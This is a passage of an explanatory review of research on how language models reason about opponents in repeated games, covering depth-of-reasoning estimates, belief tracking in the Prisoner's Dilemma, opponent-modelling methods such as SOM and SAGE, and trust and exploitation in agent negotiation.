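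The level-k model assumes that each player expects everyone else to be exactly one step behind. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player expects a mixture of all the lower steps. The usual version assumes that the number of steps people take follows a Poisson distribution with average *τ*. A step-*k* player then believes that the share of others at step *j* is:

share(*j*) = (*τ*^*j* / *j*!) ÷ (sum of *τ*^*m* / *m*! for *m* = 0 to *k* − 1)

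*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) gives the example of *τ* = 1.5, where a step-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. Their guesses would average 40, so the step-2 player guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7. A step-3 player guesses 23.9, so an extra step changes the guess much less than in the level-k model.

### Who lies and who believes

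Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, applies limited reasoning to signals. His starting point is the Allies' decision in 1944 to feint at Calais and land in Normandy. If both sides were fully rational and knew it, the Germans would have had no reason to believe a costless signal from an enemy. Lying makes more sense if some players reason only a few steps:

| Player | Expects to face | What it does |
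|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller | – | Attacks where it said it would |
| Believer | A truth-teller | Defends the place named |
| Liar | A believer | Attacks the other place |
| Inverter | A liar | Defends the other place |
| Double bluffer | An inverter | Attacks where it said it would |

The Claude agent that went to the El Farol bar whenever the Llamas said they were going was playing like an inverter.

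Crawford's model also includes rational players who allow for the limits of the others. In some cases they exploit the less rational players without being fooled, but to do this they must know roughly how many believers there are. The lecture slides *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* assign payoffs to the D-Day example. The Allies gain 1 by landing in an undefended Normandy and lose 1 if the Germans are waiting there. If the Germans are either believers or inverters, a feint at Calais followed by a landing in Normandy gains more than it loses on average only if the chance of facing a believer is above one half, and the Allies cannot work out that chance by reasoning more steps ahead.

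The truth-teller and the double bluffer also do the same thing, so if B has kept every signal so far, A can't tell from the record which one it is facing. Once A began to believe B, an honest B would still keep its word, but a double bluffer would start to lie.

### Estimates of depth

In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a guessing game in which the target was 0.8 times the average guess. They measured depth of reasoning as the number of times 50 must be multiplied by the target fraction to reach the average guess. When GPT-4 answered directly, its depth was 0.25, or an average guess of about 47. By the same measure, people playing with a target of two-thirds of the average had a depth of 0.87 in a laboratory, and game theorists had a depth of 2.63.

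GPT-4 reached 1.18 when the software first had it predict the other players' choices in separate queries, and 1.89 when those predictions were based on a further layer of predictions. Against opponents that answered directly, GPT-4 won 82% of rounds with one layer of prediction and 77% with two. Against opponents that used one layer, it won 52% with one layer and 60% with two. Each figure comes from about 100 rounds, so these differences could be due to chance, but they fit the theory that a player should reason exactly one step ahead of its opponents.

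Models trained to reason before answering did better. Kader and Lee tested several in two-player guessing games where each player has its own target and range of numbers. They estimated that OpenAI's o1-preview took an average of 2.84 steps, compared with 1.94 for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and 1.78 for people. The margin of error for o1-preview (1.78 to 4.08) overlaps with that for people (0.81 to 3.00).

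A model's estimated depth also varies a lot between games. For o1-preview, it was 4.42 in the two-thirds game but only 1.21 in the 11–20 game, where people reached 3.14. In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20.

*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) fitted both models of reasoning to the choices of six older language models in 15 small games. The average levels ranged from about 0.4 to 1.3. They rose for all six language models when the prompt included every past round, and mostly fell when the players could discuss the game with another copy of the same model acting as an adviser.

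How many steps ahead a model reasons can also depend on whom it thinks it is playing. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) asked 28 models to play the two-thirds game against humans and against other AI models. For the 21 models that clearly distinguished between the two, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. Kim interprets this as self-awareness, but a model could make the same guesses if it had read that people guess fairly high and assumed that AIs would guess 0.

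A model that guesses 20 may be able to reason much further than two steps ahead but expect its opponents to stop after one. An estimate of depth from a single choice therefore reflects both how far the player can reason and how far it thinks the others will.

People still outperform language models in some games, as *Not Yet* (2026) reports from a tournament of Colonel Blotto. In this game, players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. No division is best against every opponent. There was little evidence that people changed their strategies when models' entries joined the pool of opponents, so their advantage probably did not come from adapting to how the models played.

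### When a game cannot show depth

The two-thirds game and the 11–20 game appear in decades of economics papers, which are probably in the models' training data, so a model could give a sophisticated answer from memory. Kader and Lee suspected this when they changed the target to four-thirds of the average, which makes guesses rise with each step of reasoning instead of fall. The estimated number of steps fell to 0.95 for o1-preview and to zero for the other five models. But the estimate for people was only 0.36, so this version may be harder, or the method may measure reasoning badly in it.

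*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites two other 2026 studies that provide more direct evidence. In one, models did much worse on games with randomly generated payoffs than on familiar games. In the other, they kept playing a familiar game's standard strategy after changes to the payoffs made a different strategy correct.

A second problem is that players who reason to different depths may choose the same action. Zhang and Sarkar show this with a simplified version of a bargaining game that Zhang, Mao and colleagues used. Two agents split a pool of items. Each gets what it claims if the claims are compatible, and otherwise both get nothing.

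Suppose the pool is three peppers and two cherries, and a level-0 agent claims two peppers and one cherry. The best response is to claim everything that is left, so a level-1 agent claims one pepper and one cherry. A level-2 agent responds to that by claiming two peppers and one cherry, the same as the level-0 agent. An observer could not tell the level-0 and level-2 agents apart, just as A could not tell an honest neighbour from a double bluffer.

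Teo's experiments have a similar limitation. Small models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family played ten rounds of a public goods game, and their contributions stayed flat or rose, whereas people's usually fall. The models also did not defect in the last round when the prompt told them which round it was. Teo concludes that each model retrieves a fixed level for a type of game and does not update it during play. But a player always earns the most in this game by contributing nothing, so players at every level from 1 upwards should make the same choice. The contributions therefore can't show how many steps ahead the models were reasoning, though they may show that the models did not adapt.

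To measure depth up to level *K*, a game therefore needs a different action for each level from 0 to *K*. Zhang and Sarkar call this level-K distinguishability.

### Four games with a different action for each level

Their study, published in August 2026, used one new game and adapted three existing ones:

| Game | Rules | Actions from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Ask for 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent or 8 for exactly 1 less | 70, 68, 66 … 50 |
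| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 and pay the bid, win or lose. The higher bid wins 12, and each player gets 6 in a tie | 0, 1, 2 … 10 |
| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20. If the demands total 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise the lower demand earns 80% of its amount and the higher earns nothing; equal demands earn nothing | 20, 19, 18 … 11, then 9 |
| Ring 11–20 | Five players in a circle each ask for 1 to 20 and receive it, plus 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and 3 for exactly 7 more than the right neighbour | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

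In the modified 11–20 game, a level-0 player ignores the bonuses and asks for 70. A level-1 player expects 70 and asks for 68, which earns 68 + 24 = 92. Asking for 69 would earn 69 + 8 = 77, and asking for 70 would earn 70. A level-2 player expects 68 and asks for 66, and each further level asks for 2 less, down to 50 at level 10.

A model could work out the first step here and then just repeat the subtraction. This shortcut fails in the ring game, where the first three steps each subtract 3 but the fourth goes from 11 up to 18, not down to 8.

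The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B against opponents at levels 0 to 9, with 20 trials per level in each game. The correct answer was always one level above the opponent, so it required one to ten steps of reasoning.

### When the model knows the opponent's level

In the first part of the study, the prompt specified how deeply the opponent reasoned. Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek chose the right action in 84% to 93% of trials in the two-player games and 71% to 87% in the ring game. Current models can therefore usually work out a chain of ten best responses.

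Sonnet was right in 41% to 54% of trials and within one level of the right answer in at least 91%. Beyond level 4, it consistently fell one level short. In its written reasoning, it worked out each best response correctly but took too few steps. For example, a level-5 opponent asks for 60 in the modified 11–20 game, so the best response is 58. A player one level short expects the opponent to ask for 62 and therefore asks for 60.

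That is a large mistake, because asking for 60 earns 60, whereas asking for 58 would have earned 82. The prompt may have caused it. It described opponents at levels 0 to 3 in words, such as "a basic strategic thinker", but used a number for those from level 4 upwards. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of this change in wording from the effect of greater depth.

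The models nearly always acted on the beliefs they wrote down, so Sonnet's problem was not the gap between belief and action that Sobotka and colleagues found.

### When the model sees only past moves

In the second part, the prompt did not describe the opponent. The model could instead look up 30 of its past moves. These were noisy, meaning that the opponent most often chose the action for its level but sometimes chose another, especially one that paid nearly as well. Accuracy fell when there was a lot of noise. The table gives the results for the clearest setting:

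| Game | Right when told the level | Right when shown 30 moves | Score of a perfect payoff-maximiser shown the moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 80–91% | about 80% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% | about 44% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% | about 10% |
| Nash demand | 49–88% | under 3% | 0% |

Much of the difference between these four games comes from the scoring, though the models appear to understand their opponents in the first game and hardly at all in the last. GPT-5.4 also did much better in hide-and-seek when the prompt supplied a belief than when the model had to infer one.

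Zhang and Sarkar counted an answer as right if it was the best response to the action for the opponent's level, which was usually the opponent's most common move. A different reply often earns more against a noisy opponent. The last column shows how their method would score a player that knew the exact probability of every move and always chose the reply with the highest expected payoff. These figures follow from the formula the researchers used to generate the moves.

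The Nash demand game shows the problem most clearly. A level-1 opponent's most common demand is 19, but it demands 19 only 41% of the time and otherwise usually demands a little less. The scoring counts 18 as the right answer, but 18 earns nothing if the opponent demands anything from 3 to 18. On average, 18 earns about 5.9 points, while 15 earns about 10.5. A model that chose 15 would have played very well, but the scoring would treat its choice as wrong and three levels too deep.

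In this game, the reply with the highest expected payoff counts as wrong at every level. Scores under 3% therefore don't show that the models misread their opponents, or that they played well. The researchers have released their logs, so someone could calculate how much each choice would have earned.

In the auction, the most profitable bid is usually one higher than the scored answer, because the opponent sometimes bids more than usual. A perfect payoff-maximiser would be within one level of the scored answer 90% of the time, and the models were within one level 78% to 90% of the time. This suggests that many of their apparent errors were sensible bids. In the ring game, however, the models matched the scored answer more often than a payoff-maximiser would, so they must sometimes have responded to the opponent's most common move when a safer choice would have earned more.

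### Too many steps, or too few

Zhang and Sarkar report errors at both ends of the range. Against a level-0 opponent, one best response is enough, but the models' actions went several steps further, even when the models described the opponent correctly in their written beliefs.

The level-0 opponent differed between the two parts of the study, however. When the prompt described the opponent, it always chose a particular action, such as asking for 70, but when the model saw the opponent's past moves instead, those moves were random numbers from the whole range. In the auction, each extra point bid against a random opponent costs 1 and adds about 1.09 to the expected winnings, so the best bid is the maximum, 10. The scoring counts this bid as ten steps of reasoning when it should count as one. Some of the models' excess steps may therefore have been good replies to a random opponent.

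A level-9 opponent in the modified 11–20 game usually asks for 52, so the answer scored as correct is 50. The models identified the opponent almost perfectly, but in 64 of 80 trials they went back to the level-0 choice of 70.

Asking for 70 was the better choice, although it looks like a failure to act on a correct belief. Asking for 70 guarantees 70. Asking for 50 earns 50, plus a bonus of 24 if the opponent asks for 52, so it is better only if the chance of that is above 83%. Because the opponent's play was noisy, the chance was about 76%, and asking for 50 would have earned about 68 on average.

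Between these extremes, the scored answer in the modified 11–20 game is also the most profitable one, and the models chose it at least nine times out of ten. But a model can respond to an opponent who mostly asks for 60 by asking for 58, without identifying the opponent as level 5. A model that uses past moves well in one game may therefore still be unable to predict how the same opponent would reason in a new one.

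### Reasoning about the opponent's expectations

When the models worked from past moves, they sometimes wrote that the opponent expected them to make a particular choice. Zhang and Sarkar compared accuracy in those trials with accuracy in the rest, across all three levels of noise:

| Model | Trials that mentioned the opponent's expectations | Accuracy in those trials | Accuracy in the rest | Overall accuracy |
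|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 40% | 19% | 21% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 28% | 30% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 21% | 16% | 18% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 66% | 21% | 10% | 18% |

All four models were more accurate when they mentioned the opponent's expectations, but this is only a correlation. The models may have mentioned them more often when the moves showed a clear pattern, or in games where the scored answer was easier to reach. Either would produce the same correlation even if mentioning expectations had no effect on accuracy.

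Zhang and Sarkar also say that better-performing models reasoned this way more often. If anything, the overall figures suggest the opposite, since Sonnet was the most accurate model and reasoned this way least often. A better test would tell a model to write down the opponent's expectations in a random half of the trials and compare what it earned in each half. Sohail and colleagues' experiment suggests the result would need careful interpretation, because asking models to predict an opponent raised their scores even when the predictions were poor.

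An agent can reason deeply without knowing how deeply a particular opponent reasons. At the reservoir, A could work out that B will lie if it expects A to believe it, and tell the truth if it expects A to assume the opposite of what it says. More steps of reasoning would only make A's prediction alternate between a lie and the truth. To choose between these predictions, A needs evidence of what B expects, such as whether B's honesty changes after A starts to rely on its word.

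## Why do models settle on a wrong picture of an opponent, and what helps?

A can only learn how B treats someone who relies on its word by sometimes relying on it. An agent's own moves therefore help determine what evidence it gets, and a few poor moves can leave it with a record that supports the wrong conclusion. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, published in November 2026, researchers at Columbia University traced how this happened to a small reasoning model by following its chain of thought sentence by sentence.

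### Reading a belief before the reasoning ends

The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, has 14 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. It played 250 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each 30 rounds long. Both players earned 3 points in a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other got nothing. The prompt listed the last ten rounds and gave a 70% chance that the game would continue after the current round.

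The model played 50 games against each of five simple programs:

| Opponent | What it does | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates every round | Defect |
| Always defect | Defects every round | Defect |
| Random | Cooperates half the time | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the model's previous move | Cooperate |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the model defects once, then always defects | Cooperate, or defect once triggered |

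To find out what the model believed partway through its reasoning, the researchers cut the text off after each sentence and asked the model which of the five strategies the opponent was using. They recorded the probability it gave to each answer letter to see how its belief changed from one sentence to the next. They tracked its choice in the same way, by asking whether to cooperate or defect.

The game prompt did not name the strategies, but the question about the opponent did. The model may therefore have identified tit-for-tat only because the question listed it.

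Some sentences in a chain of thought may have no effect on what follows. To test this, the researchers deleted sentences one at a time and measured how much the model's probabilities for the words of each later sentence changed. Nearby sentences usually affect each other more than distant ones, so the researchers compared each change with the average for sentences the same distance apart. They counted two sentences as linked only if the change was at least eight times that average.

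In one round against the program that always cooperated, deleting the model's first summary of the opponent's record markedly changed the later sentences, where the model settled on its belief. The probability of defecting jumped within about five sentences of that point. The deletion shows that the summary influenced the later text, but not that the final move depended on it.

### Belief first, then the move

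Across all five opponents, changes in belief predicted later changes in the choice better than the reverse. The belief typically settled 29% of the way through the text against constant defection, 40% against constant cooperation and 88% against tit-for-tat. The choice typically settled at 98%. This order is consistent with belief guiding the choice but doesn't prove it, since a model that always decides in the last few lines would show much the same pattern.

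Reasoning helped against every opponent except tit-for-tat:

| Opponent | Right opponent, before reasoning | Right opponent, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

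Some of the improvement has little to do with learning about the opponent. Before reasoning, the model leaned towards cooperation to a similar degree (66% to 73%) against constant cooperation, constant defection, random play and tit-for-tat. After reasoning, it leaned towards defection against all four. Defection was the best move against three of them, including the random program, which the model usually failed to identify. Against tit-for-tat, this shift halved the model's chance of making the best move.

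The model also dropped correct beliefs. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where it settled on the wrong opponent, it had held the right answer earlier in the text. In round 10 of one game, the probability of tit-for-tat stayed close to 1 from about sentence 50 to sentence 67. At sentence 67, the model went back to one of its own earlier defections. By sentence 75, the probability of tit-for-tat had fallen almost to zero, and the probability of defecting had started to rise.

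The 94.6% figure is less striking than it looks, because the model's favourite changed often and a round could have dozens of readings. If each reading had an independent one-in-five chance of favouring tit-for-tat, at least one of 13 readings would favour it about 94.5% of the time. Real readings aren't independent, but the figure still needs a baseline, such as how often tit-for-tat was briefly the favourite in games against constant defection.

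As the games went on, the model expressed less confusion and more confidence, whether or not its belief was true. The researchers call this premature commitment, but the belief about tit-for-tat usually settled late in the text. Each round's prompt contained past moves but none of the model's earlier reasoning, so a wrong belief could carry over to the next round only through the moves it had led to.

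### How the model spoiled its own evidence

Tit-for-tat copies the model, so if the model keeps defecting, tit-for-tat does too. The record then looks exactly like a game against constant defection:

| What the last ten rounds show | Programs that fit |
|---|---|
| Both players always cooperated | Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger |
| Both players always defected | Always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger |
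| The model cooperated once between defections, and the opponent cooperated only in the next round | Tit-for-tat |
| The model defected once between cooperative moves, and the opponent kept cooperating | Always cooperate |

The random program could also produce any of these records, but it makes a particular run of ten moves only about once in 1,000 tries.

An observer who initially thinks the five programs equally likely and then sees ten rounds of mutual defection should put the chance of tit-for-tat at about one third. The model's average belief in tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. The later average is not unreasonable in itself, but the games increasingly split into those where the model identified tit-for-tat and those where it did not, even though the record of play often left the opponent's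 program uncertain.

The ten-round window made this worse. Tit-for-tat always cooperates in round 1 and a constant defector never does, so that round is enough to tell them apart, but from round 12 onwards it was outside the window.

The model could have recovered the information by cooperating once. With a 70% chance of another round, continued mutual defection is worth 3.33 points on average. Alternatively, the model could cooperate once, defect in the next round while it watched the opponent's reply, and return to cooperation for good if the opponent had cooperated. That plan is worth 6.93 points against tit-for-tat and 2.33 against an opponent that defects regardless. If *p* is the chance of tit-for-tat, the test is worthwhile when:

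6.93*p* + 2.33(1 − *p*) > 3.33, or *p* > 0.22

An observer who put the chance at one third should therefore have tried it. Part of the model's mistake was not experimenting. Better reasoning about the same ten rounds would have fixed this only if it had led the model to test its opponent.

A record of signals is less vulnerable to this problem. At the reservoir, A sees how much B pumped whether or not A relied on B's announcement. A would lose evidence only if B behaved differently towards a neighbour who trusted it.

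The researchers also looked inside the model for words it was close to producing but had not written. In round 17 of a tit-for-tat game, "exploit" appeared among the leading candidates 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model used it. In 73.9% of rounds, words about exploitation surfaced internally but never appeared in the text. The researchers see this as a sign of unspoken fear of exploitation. But these words were more common against the program that always cooperated than against the one that always defected, so they may often have reflected the model's chance to exploit its opponent.

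The study covers only one model and opponents whose rules never change. Some larger models were good at finding fixed patterns in rock-paper-scissors, and they might also avoid this mistake.

### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

When an agent fails to adjust to an opponent, the cause could be missing history, a wrong inference, premature commitment or a correct belief that it does not act on. Each predicts a different result in an experiment:

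| Explanation | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Missing history | Forecasts improve when the prompt includes the full record, and even a perfect calculator does badly without it |
| Wrong inference | A calculator forecasts well from the same text but the model does not, and the model plays well when the prompt supplies the correct belief |
| Premature commitment | The same evidence in a different order produces a different belief, or a fresh start on the same record corrects the mistake |
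| Correct belief not acted on | The forecast is right but the action is not the best response to it |

More history does not always help. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when shown two past rounds, but only 20.6% when shown 80. Early defections stayed in the prompt and kept retaliation going. The experiment measured cooperation rather than the accuracy of beliefs, so the model may have understood its opponent better with the longer record and still played worse.

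The evidence for wrong inference is stronger. GPT-5.4 chose far better in hide-and-seek when Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B's internal belief changed too little after each new move as games went on. The opponent's first and most recent moves were also the easiest to recover from the model's internal activity, and its middle moves were the hardest. The researchers suggest that an opponent could exploit this by behaving well at the start and near the end but breaking its pattern in the middle.

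*Martingale Score* (2025) tests for premature commitment using the fact that someone following Bayes' rule cannot expect to change their mind in a particular direction. If A gives B a 70% chance of being honest but expects further thought to raise that to 80%, it should already have said 80%. A model is therefore entrenching its beliefs if they predictably move further towards the side they started on. In the tit-for-tat games, a researcher could also run the same round many times. If the model sometimes ended up certain that its opponent was playing tit-for-tat and sometimes certain that it always defected, the difference would come from the path the model's reasoning happened to take.

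It is harder to show that a model fails to act on its beliefs, because the belief it states may not be the one it uses. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) scored three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters at every decision in five games with hidden information. The models' stated beliefs about what the opponent was hiding were poor. On average, a model would have had to move 25% to 29% of its probability to match the correct belief for an opponent playing an equilibrium strategy. The models also chose a best response to their own stated belief only 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% by chance. The researchers asked for the belief in a separate question, so a mismatch could mean that the model acted on something it did not state.

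Sometimes models choose badly for reasons unrelated to the opponent. Sobotka and colleagues found that models often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled "A", but a much lower probability when it was labelled "B". In a navigation task in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found a similar gap when a model chose between uncertain rewards: 89% of its written rationales were correct, but its actions did not reliably follow them. Gemini's ignored warning in Payne's crisis simulation could be another example.

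The tit-for-tat games probably combine several of these problems. The window removed useful history, and the model was often too sure of what remained. It also failed to act fully on correct beliefs. It settled on the right opponent in 51% of rounds, but its average probability of cooperating across all rounds was only 35%. Even if it never cooperated in the other rounds, its average in the rounds it got right was at most 68%.

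### Building a model of the opponent before predicting

One remedy is to make the agent work out how an opponent decides before it predicts the next move. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, do this with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from what an opponent sees to what it does. Their software builds and uses the diagram as follows:

1. It starts with a direct arrow from each thing the agent can observe to the opponent's action.
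2. After each of the opponent's moves, the language model writes a possible explanation.
3. A second query turns this into a short chain with at most one hidden step, such as low health leading to urgency and then to a high bid.
4. The software counts how often each hidden step recurs and keeps the two most common.
5. To make a prediction, the model works through the diagram in order, with the help of stored examples of reasoning that led to correct predictions about that opponent.

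The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o, an old model by now, in a game where five players try to guess 0.8 times the average. To see what each part contributed, they added the parts one at a time:

| Version | Average forecast error | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With direct arrows | 30.4% | 19% |
| With hidden steps | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rare steps removed | 26.9% | 54% |
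| With stored examples | 25.3% | 61% |

The direct arrows account for most of the gain in accuracy, but most of the extra wins come from the hidden steps. This may be because a small improvement in a forecast can decide who comes closest to the target, or because the diagram also helped the model choose its own number.

In the guessing game, the full method won 53% of rounds across seven sets of opponents, compared with 45% for the next best method, the K-level reasoning that Zhang, Mao and colleagues had tried with GPT-4. Evenly matched players would win about 20% to 30%. Each method played only 50 rounds against each set of opponents. In an auction where players bid for water to stay alive, agents using the full method survived 7.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.1 for those using K-level reasoning.

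With this method, a guessing game took about 97,000 tokens while the software was still building the diagram and 36,000 once the diagram was fixed, compared with 4,400 for GPT-4o alone. Some of the gain over GPT-4o alone may come from the extra computation.

A transfer test gives better evidence that the diagram and examples contain useful knowledge of the opponent. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, the diagram and examples that GPT-4o had built. Llama's forecast error fell from 76.1% to 45.8%, and its share of wins rose from 7% to 31%.

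SOM mainly addresses wrong inference, and it could make premature commitment worse. It keeps the explanations that recur most often, so it might discard the one that accounts for a single, very damaging betrayal. It also stores the reasoning behind any correct prediction, even if the reasoning was wrong and the prediction was correct by luck. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows are inferred patterns rather than verified causes.

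The researchers did test SOM in Undercover, a game of concealment. Three players receive the same word and the fourth receives a related one. They all describe their words and then vote on who is the odd one out. SOM did better than the other methods at both finding the odd one out and playing that role. But players in this game hide who they are, rather than announcing an action and then doing something else.

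### Giving the agent a summary

*SAGE*, published in September 2026, moves most of the work of estimating the opponent from the language model to separate software. The software compares the opponent's past play with profiles of several styles, such as "Conservative" or "Bluffer", and puts a short list of probabilities in the prompt. To calculate them, it gives 85% of the weight to the whole history and 15% to the last ten games.

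The prompt also contains the recommendation of an equilibrium strategy, which is hard for any opponent to exploit. The model starts from this recommendation and changes it if the opponent's style suggests something better. If the software finds similar past situations, it adds a few possibilities the model may have overlooked.

The tests used DeepSeek v4 flash with its reasoning mode turned off. It played a small form of poker (Leduc Hold'em), a bidding game with visible past bids (Goofspiel) and Liar's Dice, in which players make claims about dice they can only partly see. The figures are average payoffs per game against six styles of opponent:

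| Game | Plain model | Opponent summary only | Full SAGE | SAGE without the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc Hold'em | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Goofspiel | 1.44 | 2.05 | 2.74 | 1.77 |

Full SAGE raised payoffs by 46%, 128% and 90% respectively, but the opponent summary made a large difference only in Goofspiel, where the software identified every style correctly within the first ten games. In Liar's Dice it consistently misclassified a conservative opponent as random, and removing the summary lowered the average payoff by only 0.06 points a game. Each average covers 360 games, so a difference that small could easily be chance. The equilibrium recommendation contributed much more than the summary.

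The summary can make up for missing history because it keeps information from games no longer in the prompt. It also reduces wrong inferences when the software can tell the styles apart. Listing several styles with probabilities may discourage the model from settling on one too early. But Sobotka and colleagues found that putting a model's decoded beliefs into its prompt changed its actions without reliably raising its payoff, so a good summary may not be enough if the model uses it badly.

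The researchers also changed the opponent's style halfway through 40 games. After the change, SAGE earned 236 points in Goofspiel, compared with 139 for the plain model. In Liar's Dice, where a bluffer became conservative, SAGE earned 24 points, the same as the equilibrium strategy, which does not estimate the opponent. The weighting could slow adaptation, because even complete certainty about the last ten games can contribute only 15 percentage points to the belief in a new style.

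SAGE's test involves something closer to lying than SOM's guessing game or auction does, because the bluffer can make false claims when it bids in Liar's Dice. But those claims are about dice already rolled, and bluffing is part of the game. The software also tracks how often an opponent raises or challenges, not how often its claims are false. Neither SAGE nor SOM was tested against an opponent that promises an action and then doesn't take it.

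Another remedy is to change the model's weights, as Xie and colleagues did by fine-tuning on opponents' action probabilities. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) instead has the model play the opponent's part during bargaining.

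## What does it mean for negotiation and exploitation between AI agents?

The value of an offer depends on how likely the other side is to honour it. Suppose agent A has a spare pump to rent out. One neighbour offers $110 a week but pays only 70% of the time, so the offer is worth $77. Another offers $95 and pays 95% of the time, which is worth about $90. If A has learned nothing about either neighbour, it will take the $110 offer and lose about $13 a week on average. The reliable neighbour also loses the rental despite its good record, so it has less reason to keep paying reliably.

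Learning how reliable an opponent is helps an agent only if it acts on what it learns. Llama, for example, still lost to companions it distrusted. Even an agent that does so can lose heavily if its opponent knows how it learns.

### Small promises before a large one

Suppose B sells A part of its share of the water, and A pays the evening before. Each purchase costs $100, and the water is worth $130 to A and $90 to B. A buys water nine times, and each time B leaves it in the reservoir as agreed. By the counting rule, B's reliability is now estimated at 10/11, or 0.91.

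Then a drought comes, and B offers fifty times as much water for $5,000. The water would be worth $6,500 to A, so A expects to gain about $900 (0.91 × $6,500 − $5,000) and pays. B keeps the money and pumps the water itself. A has made $270 on the nine small purchases and lost $5,000 on the large one.

Cheating on a small sale would have gained B only $90, while cheating on the large one gained it $4,500, so a seller planning to cheat on the large sale would also have kept the nine small promises. If A had initially thought there was a 25% chance that B would cheat once enough was at stake, the nine small sales should not have changed that estimate. The expected value of the large purchase would then have been 0.75 × $6,500 − $5,000, or −$125, so A should have refused.

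A would not have been much safer if it had been slower to trust B. A purchase is worthwhile only if B's reliability is above 0.77, and the counting rule's estimate passes that level after three kept promises. If A had started as though it had already seen one kept promise and four broken ones, B would have had to keep 13 promises. But B makes $10 on every honest sale, so it would have earned money while it waited. A would have been safer buying the water in ten instalments of $500, because B could then have taken at most $500 before A stopped paying.

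### Simulating the opponent before making an offer

An agent can also use its history with an opponent to test an offer before making it. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Google and the University of Maryland, February 2026) tried this in two games that agents played repeatedly against the same opponent.

In the first game, a seller with a private cost of 43 bargains with a buyer whose private limit is 63. A deal divides the 20-point difference between the two players, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In the second game, one player has 25 units of resource X and 5 of Y but values Y five times as much. Its partner has the reverse holdings and preferences. If each gave the other all 25 units of the resource it values less, both would gain 50 points.

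Ordinary agents showed little sign of adapting. Two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents played the buyer-seller game 20 times with each of 49 combinations of bargaining styles, such as "cunning" and "desperate". In most combinations, an agent's average reward was about the same in the last five games as in the first five, even though the agents' prompts included the earlier negotiations and instructions to improve. This is only limited evidence that they failed to learn, because one side's gain on the price is the other's loss, so rewards could also have stayed flat if both agents had learned equally well.

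The new method adds several steps before each message:

1. The agent thinks of five different strategies and writes a message for each.
2. Another copy of a language model reads the past negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and plays its part.
3. The software simulates the rest of the negotiation for each message.
4. The agent sends the message that led to the highest simulated reward.

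The table shows how much this method and others raised the average reward of three models playing the buyer. The original table gives no unit for these gains, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the size of the gains.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer thinking | +2.0 | −0.4 | – |
| A model ranks the messages without simulation | +0.7 | +4.1 | −1.8 |
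| The agent imagines all the outcomes in one response | 0.0 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| Simulated opponent, but no brainstorming of strategies | −1.2 | +1.6 | −1.8 |
| Full method | +3.0 | +10.0 | +4.8 |

The full method had the highest average in 11 of 12 comparisons across both games and both roles, though its lead was often within the margin of error. It also did better than three published methods that put advice or past experience into the prompt. Brainstorming accounts for much of the gain, since simulation without it barely improved the buyers' results.

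The best evidence of learning is that, as the history grew, the simulated opponent more often picked the same message that a simulation with the real opponent would have picked. The method also kept its advantage when the seller's cost changed from game to game, so it was not just memorising a price. However, with four candidate messages, Gemini used about 11 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, and going from four to ten messages more than doubled token use without a clear gain.

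In both games, a deal took effect as soon as the players agreed to it, so the agents could learn how an opponent bargained but never had to learn whether it would keep its promises. If opponents could break promises, the method might make an agent too trusting, because the simulated opponent has instructions to assume the best outcome for the agent whenever it is unsure.

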